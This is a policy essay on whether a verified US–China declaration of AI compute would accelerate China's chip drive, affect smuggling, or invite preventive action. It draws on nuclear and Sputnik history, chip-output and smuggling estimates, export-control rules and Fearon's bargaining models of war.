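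The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August. On 12 August it released Henry Smyth's *Smyth Report* (1945), the official public history of the Manhattan Project, which described how it had built the atomic bomb. On 20 August Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a new, all-out Soviet effort to build one.

The dates don't show whether Stalin was reacting to the bomb or to the report, but earlier events suggest he was reacting to the bomb. The Soviet Academy of Sciences had set up a uranium committee in April 1940, according to Time, and the German invasion halted the research the next year. Soviet physicists resumed it midway through the war, the historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project sent home details of the American work. On 24 July 1945 President Truman told Stalin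 about a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin "showed no special interest", according to Truman's account, which the US State Department reprints.

Stalin had known about the American atomic project for some time but had run only a modest one of his own before the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. David Holloway's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* says that Stalin and the rest of the leadership saw the bombing as directed against the Soviet Union.

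The Smyth Report probably helped the Soviet programme more than it motivated it. It described which methods of making bomb material had worked, and this could save a follower from dead ends. The Soviets translated it quickly and read it closely. Their edition included a sentence about a problem that had nearly stopped the American reactors, although the Americans had cut that sentence from the later edition the translators mainly used. A list of chips and data centres would give a rival far less help of this kind.

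A compute declaration would be closer to a count of atomic bombs. The United States kept its count secret, and had only about nine bombs at the end of 1946. Soviet leaders raced to build their own without knowing that number, and disclosing it might even have encouraged them.

A lack of materials and industry slowed the Soviets down. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, knew that an American-led trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. In November 1945 he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if they worked in complete secrecy. They tested one in August 1949. Gordin concludes that Groves was right about the obstacles but failed to allow for Stalin, who could starve the civilian economy, strip factories from Eastern Europe and send prospectors across Central Asia. Uranium also turned out to be fairly plentiful.

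In terms of the contest model, Stalin thought that defeat would be disastrous and that he could close the gap. The Soviet Union needed only a handful of bombs to end the American monopoly, but China could not achieve anything comparable with so few chips.

### Sputnik

The American reaction to Sputnik shows that a demonstration can alarm a rival far more than an announcement. The Soviet Union said in 1955 that it planned to launch a satellite, and in August 1957 it announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, but most Americans paid little attention. The American public was alarmed when the satellite launched on 4 October 1957 and anyone with the right radio could hear it beeping overhead.

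President Eisenhower tried to play down Sputnik, but others had reasons to emphasize it. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened hearings in November 1957. Supporters of federal school funding had been losing in Congress for years, but in 1958 they won about a billion dollars for science, mathematics and language education. Congress created NASA the same year.

The United States had the larger economy and could catch up, and it began to do so by launching its own satellite in January 1958. Being behind also led it to spend far more on a different contest that suited it better. After the Soviets put the first man into orbit in April 1961, President Kennedy asked for a space project that his country could win. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun recommended a Moon landing because it needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as anything the Soviets had, so both countries would have to start almost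 from scratch.

A chip declaration would be more like the 1955 announcement than the launch of Sputnik in 1957. The nearest thing to Sputnik in AI so far may be Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026 and that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic chose the quotation and had an interest in promoting its model, but a list of chip serial numbers seems unlikely to provoke the same reaction.

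### What set off China's chip drive

The timing of the main Chinese measures of 2025 and 2026 matches American restrictions better than it matches news about American capacity, though not perfectly. If such news drives Chinese spending, the measures should follow it.

| Date | Chinese measure | US action shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Guidelines for data infrastructure, with about 2 trillion yuan of investment expected over five years | Limits on memory exports, December 2024 |
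| August 2025 | Data centres must buy at least half their chips from Chinese suppliers | Ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in April, reversed in July |
| November 2025 | State-funded data centres may not use foreign accelerators | Trade truce, late October |
| June 2026 | Draft data centre plan with at least 80 percent local technology | Wider licence rules for Chinese-owned companies abroad, May 2026 |
| September 2026 | Electronics plan that puts chips first | The same May rules |

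Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* reports the August and November measures and says that data centres less than 30 percent complete had to remove their foreign chips. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* calls the June plan Beijing's most aggressive effort yet to lay a foundation for AI. But Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had given the same total in January 2025. Only the 80 percent target and the plan to fund the buildout largely with government bonds seem to be new.

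None of these measures clearly followed a revelation about how much compute the United States has. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion American data centre project, in January 2025, but three Chinese agencies could hardly have drafted the guidelines in response within the month. The lack of a clear link is only weak evidence against a response, because American companies announce new data centres so often that a general reaction to them would be hard to spot.

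There is more direct evidence that export controls mattered. Industry insiders cited by People's Daily Online linked the timing of the September plan to the controls, and the plan refers to solving "choke points". Investment has had a similar focus. Chinese chip firms set up a 3.91 billion yuan fund in June as American curbs tightened, according to *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026). In July the state-owned insurer China Life was preparing a chip fund of about $737 million, according to *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026).

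Chan told Congress that two waves of American controls "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". The first, under the first Trump administration, cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories and kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China. The second, in 2022 and 2023, restricted AI chips and chipmaking tools. Anthropic, which lobbies for tighter controls, replies that Beijing had launched its national chip fund and its Made in China 2025 strategy years earlier. Both accounts can be true, because China already wanted its own chip industry and the controls made building one urgent by showing that Washington could cut off foreign supply.

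Relaxing the controls hasn't ended the drive either. After Washington lifted the H20 ban, China tightened its rules on foreign chips, and Fortune (2026) notes that Beijing urged its technology companies not to use the H20. Washington also agreed to shipments of the more powerful H200, but they had still not begun in June 2026. Once a government has decided it can't trust a supplier, learning how many chips the supplier has is unlikely to sway it either way.

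China's spending also doesn't look like an attempt to match American spending, even though the American figures are public. Two trillion yuan over five years is roughly $60 billion a year, which Trivium China compares with $760 billion of capital spending by the largest American cloud companies in 2026. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the Chinese figure leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and building costs less in China, but Beijing still hasn't come close to matching the American total.

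### Why more money would buy few extra chips

Even if a declaration alarmed Chinese leaders, their factories couldn't turn extra money into many more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also between six and seven times as powerful on average, so Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's total is therefore below 4 percent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 percent within the estimate's error range. Chan cites figures that put Huawei at about half of Chinese AI chip sales in 2025, so including the other Chinese makers might double these percentages.

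The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Without fast memory, a powerful processor is idle much of the time. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output by asking where the memory for each chip could come from.

| Source of memory | Huawei AI chips it could supply in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
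| Foreign HBM stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, is projected to increase its HBM production from about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. (A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory prints many chips.) Even then, Huawei would produce only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it relied on Chinese HBM, or roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

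The processors are a bottleneck too. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuits. Instead, it prints each pattern in several passes on older machines, which costs more and ruins more chips. Its chips fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's do. Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC's most advanced stable production line was already running at more than 93 percent of capacity.

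These limits roughly cap what a declaration could do. If it frightened Beijing into reaching the projected 2028 output a year early, China would gain less than a million H100-equivalents in 2027, when Nvidia will probably make tens of millions. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis found that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

Groves's mistake is a reason not to treat such forecasts as certain. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, according to a Reuters report that Chan cites, although commercial use is probably years away. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 under optimistic assumptions about memory. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than ten times Huawei's output today.

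### Efficiency and distillation

Chinese developers have been working around the chip shortage for years, and an alarmed government could push them to do more. One workaround is to get more out of each chip. Many Chinese models activate only a small part of their network for each word they process. DeepSeek has found ways for a model to keep track of long texts using fewer computing resources, and Alibaba stores its models' numbers in as few as four bits each. American labs use similar methods, but Chan says efficiency is much more central to Chinese research because compute is so scarce.

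Anthropic argues that efficiency can't replace compute, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need chips. A lab with more compute should therefore discover more of them and gain more from each. That is plausible, but Chinese labs publish many of their methods and can read what others publish, so a discovery doesn't always stay with the lab that made it.

Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is even cheaper. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). An American official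 told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap in models has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chan is closer to the second view, saying that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese labs have made real discoveries of their own.

Both methods weaken the discouragement effect. China is far behind in chips but only months behind in models, so a Chinese lab has little reason to give up when its government declares a small stock of chips. A declaration might even make distillation look more attractive, since it costs much less than building factories. But Chinese labs run short of compute every day, so they already have reason to economize without seeing an official ratio.

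### Electricity

China's largest physical advantage is electricity. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Tian and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030. OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap" that threatens the American lead. Li's article in Global Times describes electricity as Washington's limiting weakness and cites an estimate that American grid operators will be able to supply only 28 percent of the power that data centre developers have requested.

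Cheap power lets China run many inefficient chips, but China still has to obtain the chips. Inner Mongolia has plenty of wind and solar energy, yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre there, at Horinger, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Electricity would become a much bigger advantage for China if its supply of chips grew while American companies had to leave chips idle for lack of power.

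### What a declaration would add

Until about 2028, a declaration would probably add very little to China's chip output and somewhat more to its spending. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders were already lowering expectations about the race in January 2026, so the ratio would not surprise the people who allocate the money. If officials did respond with larger subsidies, much of the money would go to competing for scarce memory and space on production lines that are already full. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, has compared the rush to build data centres to building highways ahead of the traffic, and warned that some of the centres may sit idle.

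Extra money for chipmaking machines and memory factories could matter more, but only after several years. By 2030 China may be able to turn a larger budget into many millions of chips, so a declared gap would look more like one it could close. A declaration then could speed up the race more than one made now, even if the compute ratio were smaller.

Washington's behaviour could matter sooner. If American officials used a Chinese register to find suppliers and cut them off, Beijing would have to respond to a new restriction, and restrictions have driven its chip policy more clearly than any news about American strength has.

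## Smuggling, overseas rental and hidden stocks

A full Chinese register would include diverted chips, meaning those that reached China in breach of American export controls. Beijing would have to list them or declare a false total. Washington could compare that total with production and trade records, which might expose the diverted chips. If Beijing officially admitted to a shortage, Chinese companies might also want more of them.

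### The size of the diverted stock

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's compute. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000, about a fifth of the country's compute, to 1.6 million, more than half.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of smuggled chips. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and journalists described as missing or diverted in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted the weaker allegations, then scaled up the result on the assumption that investigators had found about a quarter of the total. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China's grey market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then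 added an allowance for chips that bypass the market. This gave 700,000.

The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which has little evidence behind it. Epoch AI based the rate partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also make up about nine-tenths of the compute in the allegations. The think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's figure for that year is close, but the two aren't independent because Epoch AI modelled its grey-market estimate on the CNAS work.

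In one of the two big cases, also the largest American prosecution, prosecutors have charged employees of the American server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers that went to an alleged front company. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, but Epoch AI thinks prosecutors believe at least half of the servers did. Admitted cases are far smaller. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s that probably reached China.

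Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", Quartz reported. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers do get computers with Nvidia chips into China.

### Comparing a declaration with the records

Suppose outside analysts think that a state has made 100 units of compute at home, lawfully imported 60 and retired 10. They expect it to hold 150. If it declares 190, they can't explain 40 of those units, which may be smuggled chips. If it declares 120, it may be hiding the other 30. Either gap could also have an innocent cause.

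| Declared total | Gap | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | 40 unexplained | Analysts underestimated factory output or missed old stock; owners kept old chips running longer than expected; the total includes chips abroad; the two sides convert chips differently |
| 120 | 30 missing | Factories produced fewer working chips than analysts thought; some chips broke early or sit uninstalled in warehouses; owners moved some abroad; small clusters fall below the reporting threshold; the two sides convert chips differently |

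How suspicious a gap looks depends on how accurate the records are. Suppose analysts' estimate of home production is typically off by 20 units, and their figures for imports and retirements by 5 each. If the errors are independent, the expected total is typically off by about 21. An honest state would seem to have at least 40 units too many about 3 percent of the time, and at least 30 too few about 8 percent of the time. Either result would justify questions but would not prove deception. Real estimates of Chinese production are much less accurate. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000.

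Comparing declared and expected totals also can't catch a state that chooses its declaration to match the expected figure. If that figure is 150 units, a state that holds 190 can declare 150 and match it exactly. Epoch AI's estimates are public, so China can see what total others might expect.

A register that lists chips by type is much harder to fake. China doesn't make Nvidia chips, so uncertainty about its factories' output doesn't affect how many it should have. If China lawfully bought 60 units of Nvidia hardware and lists 100, it has to explain the other 40, no matter how many chips Huawei made. The expected number of Nvidia B200s is zero, because Washington hasn't licensed them for sale to China.

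Investigators have already used this kind of comparison on a company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are the other big case in Epoch AI's list of allegations, though Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them went to China.

Trade statistics allow a similar check on countries. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But import and export records often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling. If a server assembled in Malaysia travels through Singapore, for example, Malaysia may record an export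 to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia.

China's published compute figures can easily mislead when compared with outside estimates. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had made or lawfully imported about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The official total for that date could mean either 1.6 million or 0.8 million, depending on the numerical precision behind it. The higher total would leave 400,000 H100-equivalents unexplained, which is within Epoch AI's range for smuggling, while the lower would leave 400,000 missing. Until Beijing states the precision, a critic could use the same figure to accuse it of smuggling or of concealment.

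### Listing diverted chips or leaving them out

Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal inside China, so Beijing could list them without admitting to a crime under its own law. Some purchases already appear in official Chinese records, where C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. China's customs service also seems to have recorded servers that are missing from Malaysia's records. Beijing could therefore probably find many of the diverted chips if it wanted to.

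The danger is that American investigators could use the serial numbers on the list to identify the exporter, and then the middlemen. Disclosing only a total would protect these people, which gives Beijing another reason to prefer it. An amnesty or a confidential format might also protect them.

Declaring smuggled chips would also make China look stronger. The five largest US cloud companies owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 12 times China's lawful stock. If China also declared 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the ratio would fall to about 7.5 to 1. Beijing might welcome the prestige, but American politicians would take it as proof that export controls had failed.

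China would find it hard to leave the chips out of its declaration without being detected. To keep 660,000 H100-equivalents under the draft treaty's reporting threshold of 16 per cluster, it would have to spread them over more than 41,000 sites, where they would be useless for large training runs. It would more likely leave out whole data centres, which are hard to hide. If Washington found one, it would stop believing the accurate parts of the declaration too, and its worst-case estimates could be higher than if China had declared nothing.

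### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres outside China. Epoch AI's April 2026 smuggling estimate leaves out these rentals because American rules generally allowed them at the time. Nobody outside the industry knows how much Chinese companies rent. The 2026 article *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud providers, if they track the amount, don't publish it or, as far as its author knows, share it with the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses compute unless providers have to identify their customers.

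The two governments would have to decide who declares chips that Chinese companies rent overseas from American owners. Suppose Chinese companies have 150 units at home and rent another 50 in Malaysia from an American company, and that American companies own 1,600 units in all, including those 50. The American lead is then 10.7 to 1 by ownership (1,600 to 150) but about 7.8 to 1 by use (1,550 to 200). If the United States reported what its companies own and China reported what its companies use, both reports would be accurate, but the 50 rented units would be counted twice.

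It is unclear whether a count of China's compute should include chips that Chinese labs rent overseas. Those chips can train a Chinese model as well as chips in Shanghai can, so excluding them understates what Chinese labs can do now. But Washington can cut off access to them, so including them overstates what China could rely on in a crisis.

Washington started to do this in November 2026, when the Commerce Department's export control office, BIS (2026), issued a rule on rented chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies speed by precision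 as the draft treaty does, and equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. Existing services need a licence by mid-February 2027.

The rule assigns compute by the customer's headquarters. A declaration could do the same, but that might expose Chinese companies to penalties. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also made "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals were legal, so a list of past rentals could become evidence against the companies involved.

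A headquarters rule also leaves out chips that non-Chinese companies use to run Chinese models for their customers. Bresnick (2026) reports in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Those chips help DeepSeek reach users worldwide, but they would be a poor measure of China's ability to train models.

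The least misleading approach would be to list each cluster once, with its owner, location and main customers in separate columns. Each government could then calculate whichever ratio it wanted. But cloud companies would have to hand over customer data, and host countries such as Malaysia would have to agree to include their data centres in a list exchanged between Washington and Beijing.

### Figures that would guide export controls

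China's best reason to fear an honest declaration is that American officials could use it to decide how many chips to let China buy. In a 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, proposed capping China's total compute at 10 percent of America's. Officials would judge each chip sale by its effect on China's total, which would come from a yearly intelligence estimate. They would also allow only chips that are at most slightly better than the best China makes in commercial quantities.

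Diverted chips could put China over such a cap. If the United States had 14 million H100-equivalents, China could hold 1.4 million. Its lawful stock of about 1.2 million would leave room for about 200,000 more. If it also declared 660,000 smuggled chips, it would be about 460,000 over the limit and get no licences. Moolenaar's formula adds Chinese production to chips sold into China and doesn't mention smuggled ones, but officials who wanted to limit China's total would be unlikely to ignore them.

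The two parts of the plan would also give China reasons to understate its total stock of chips and overstate the quality of its domestic ones. Declaring a higher total would lose it licences, while declaring a better domestic chip would let it buy better American ones.

Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, suggest aiming for a US lead of about 8 or 9 to 1, a little below their estimate of the current ratio. They list what officials would have to estimate, including China's existing stock, factory output, legal imports, smuggling and how long chips last. A full Chinese register would supply much of this information. They also point out that American intelligence agencies aren't set up for this kind of commercial work, and that an error in a yearly estimate would affect a whole year's orders and have effects for as long as those chips last.

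Errors under a ratio rule can hurt China too, so it would sometimes benefit from being honest about how much compute it has. Suppose Washington feared that China had 1.86 million H100-equivalents, but China could prove it had only 1.2 million. It could then buy the 200,000 more that the cap allows. This is one of the few arrangements in which China would gain something concrete by showing that it is weaker than its rival thinks. But it would work only if Beijing wanted the American chips, and Beijing has been steering its companies away from them. Chinese officials would also have to trust Congress not to lower the cap later. In the same letter, Moolenaar called for an "ever-widening gap" between the two countries, which a fixed percentage wouldn't produce.

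Chinese academics have objected to a similar demand for information. In March 2026 the US government withdrew a draft rule that would have made large foreign buyers of AI chips disclose what their data centres were for, who rented capacity in them and how the models were designed. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) called the rule "a largely one-way transparency requirement". That criticism concerned companies buying chips, whereas an exchange between governments would go both ways. But Washington could make more use of the figures, because it controls the supply of chips that China wants and Beijing has no such control over American companies' supply from Nvidia.

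The United States hasn't adopted a limit on China's total compute. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, uses a simpler ratio, limiting shipments of a product to China to half of what customers in the United States receive. Officials can check that from Nvidia's sales records without knowing anything about China's stock. Congress has moved toward banning the best chips outright, and under a ban China's total wouldn't affect how many it could buy.

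### Tracking chips after export

By 4 December 2026, three export control bills, none yet law, were close to being added to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed the day before. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require companies to track or keep inventories of the advanced AI chips they send abroad.

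An advocate of the measures estimated up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple would pass (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). China's government had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

The Chip Security Act matters most for declarations, because it would give Washington its own records of where new chips go. One way to locate a chip is to have a trusted server send it a signal and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. In March 2026 the chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But a congressman who supports the bill said Nvidia's representatives had privately told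 him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* collects the objections to an earlier version of the bill. One is that smugglers could fake signals, for instance by adding delays. But a delay makes a chip seem farther away, so a chip in China couldn't use it to appear to be next to a server in Malaysia. A thief who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location more effectively by having another machine respond in its place. CSIS also notes that a chip that doesn't respond may just be switched off, and that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it.

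The Commerce Department could choose inspections instead of signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits and doesn't require surprise ones, so owners might have time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

These measures would not find the diverted chips already in China or count Huawei's chips. Tracking would also make some Chinese buyers suspicious. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, including claims that someone could use it to track users. Nvidia denied the chip had any backdoors.

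### Whether disclosure would increase smuggling

Smuggling seems to depend mostly on price and export controls. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and a company will pay that if it can earn enough from them. Publishing an official national compute ratio of eight to one doesn't change those earnings, so it would probably have little effect on smuggling.

While the US banned exports of the H20 chip to China between April and July 2025, smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into the country, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch AI. Grey-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the ban. No government declared its compute in 2024 or 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled between those years, from 159,000 H100-equivalents to 480,000, and thinks tighter controls were part of the reason.

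A declaration could still increase demand from state-owned buyers if officials told them to close the gap at any price. The effect would probably be small, because Chinese companies already know they are short of chips and want more. Quartz describes plans for some three dozen desert data centres with more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips.

Disclosure might reduce smuggling. If inspectors checked serial numbers at every large Chinese data centre, a company that installed a smuggled chip there would risk discovery, so it would pay less for one. But if the US government used the same records to cut off legal supplies, smugglers could charge more.

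## Whether disclosure invites preventive action by the trailing state

A trailing state that expects to fall further behind might use force while it still can. A compute declaration would affect that choice mainly by changing what the state expects. China would have little reason to attack over a large but steady American lead, but it would have a strong reason if it saw signs that the lead would soon become military dominance. Chip totals are poor evidence of whether a lead is steady or about to become dominance. Nuclear weapons also make open war a terrible way to slow a rival's AI. Covert sabotage is a more realistic danger, as are risky attempts to catch up quickly, like Khrushchev's placement of missiles in Cuba.

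### When rivals disagree about who would win

War is costly, so two governments that could foresee its outcome would both do better to settle on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argues that one reason they sometimes fail to settle is that they disagree about who would win and can't easily correct each other.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1. State A thinks it would win a war with probability *p*ᴬ and that fighting would cost it *c*ᴬ, so it will accept any share larger than *p*ᴬ − *c*ᴬ. State B reasons in the same way. A division that satisfies both exists only if

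*p*ᴬ + *p*ᴮ − 1 ≤ *c*ᴬ + *c*ᴮ.

The left side measures the two states' combined overconfidence. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. If "almost certain" means 90 percent, the two estimates add up to 140 percent. A settlement could then satisfy both states only if the expected costs of war were at least 40 percent of what was at stake.

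Japan had much better intelligence about the two armies than Russia did, but it couldn't persuade Russia to be less confident. The Russians would have dismissed a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

A verified compute declaration could correct this sort of mistake if one government had badly misjudged the other's hardware. The benefit would probably be small, because few people expect chip totals to decide a war over Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that rivals will probably disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Two governments could accept the same chip count and still disagree about how much it helps their armed forces.

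Fearon also shows that states can go to war even when they agree about their relative power. A state may know exactly how strong its rival is and still misjudge how much the rival is willing to suffer over the issue in dispute, and a chip count doesn't measure that willingness.

### When both sides can see the balance shifting

Fearon's other answer applies even when two states agree about everything, including that one of them is getting stronger. The rising state could promise not to exploit its new strength, but no higher authority would make it keep the promise. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are better. In Fearon's account it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

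A simplified condition shows when this happens. Let *p*₁ be the declining state's strength now, *p*₂ its strength later, *c* the cost of war to it, and *δ* the weight it gives the whole future compared with the present. It fights now if

*p*₁(1 + *δ*) − *c* > 1 + *δp*₂.

The left side is the value of a war that settles the dispute permanently. The right side is the best peace the rising state can offer. Under that peace, the declining state gets everything at stake today and afterwards a share that matches its reduced strength. The table uses *p*₁ = 0.4, *δ* = 5 and *c* = 0.5.

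| Strength the state expects later (*p*₂) | Value of fighting now | Value of the best peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Fight |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 2.25 | Wait |

The turning point is a *p*₂ of 0.18. (In Fearon's full model, the rising state also takes advantage of its rival's reluctance to pay for a war. With these numbers, that would raise the turning point to about 0.26.)

The declining state is equally strong today in both rows, and only its forecast differs. Strength here means the chance of winning a war, which depends on a state's army, navy and geography as well as its technology. China could have an eighth of America's compute and still have a *p*₁ of 0.4 in a war close to its own coast. Declaring current chips would do little to change that figure, so a declaration could provoke a preventive attack mainly by changing *p*₂.

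Whether disclosure makes an attack more likely depends on what the trailing state already believed. Suppose it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its strength will fall to 0.10 and a 60 percent chance that it will fall only to 0.25. Its average forecast is 0.19, so it waits. If accurate disclosure reveals which decline will happen, it will attack in the 40 percent of cases where its strength will fall to 0.10.

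If the odds are reversed, so that the worse future has a 60 percent chance, the average forecast is 0.16 and the trailing state attacks without any disclosure. Accurate disclosure would prevent the attack in the 40 percent of cases where the news is good. In this example, disclosure is therefore helpful if the trailing state is already alarmed, though it is dangerous if that state is complacent.

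China currently looks closer to the complacent case. Rendall and colleagues don't think it is yet committed to racing to superintelligence, and Kyle Chan told Congress that its policymakers aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence. If they are right, revealing where the American build-up is heading could do more harm than good, provided that the disclosure did forecast a loss of power for China.

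The speed of the shift in power also matters. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts underlie several kinds of war that Fearon had treated separately. The rising state can offer the declining state at most everything at stake today, which may be enough to make up for a slow decline but not for a sudden collapse.

A rising state can also reduce the danger by limiting or giving away some of its new strength. Fearon mentions the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Compute would suit such a bargain unusually well, because Washington can sell chips or let Chinese companies rent them. The November 2026 rule instead restricted such rentals.

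### Waiting for a rival to get close

In Fearon's model, both states know when power will shift. Real governments have to guess, and *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) studies how this uncertainty affects the decision to attack. In its main case, one state has a powerful weapon and watches a rival try to build its own.

Attacking makes sense for the watching state only if the rival's success would shift power by more than the two sides together would lose in a war. Even then, the watching state usually waits, because war would bring heavy losses and the rival may be years from success. Waiting becomes riskier as the rival seems to get closer. The watching state may attack at the last moment, or it may lose the chance because the rival succeeds earlier than expected.

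Bas and Coe think this helps explain why the United States let the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note that included "drop one on Stalin". He never did, and the Soviets tested a bomb three years later. Other historians stress moral objections and a lack of military readiness, but Bas and Coe argue that Washington also expected the Soviets to take much longer.

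Their model gives a state good reason to hide its progress, because a rival that could see everything would know exactly when to attack. If the rival can see nothing, it has to spread its suspicion over many years and may never decide that it is time to attack.

They also consider a developing state that reports on its own progress. If nobody can check the report, the state will always claim to be far from success, and its rival will ignore the claim. A report that inspectors can verify reassures the rival if progress is slow but makes an attack more likely if progress is fast, so a state that is advancing quickly should reveal this late or not at all. Verifying chip counts would likewise make a modest count much more reassuring and an alarming one harder to dismiss.

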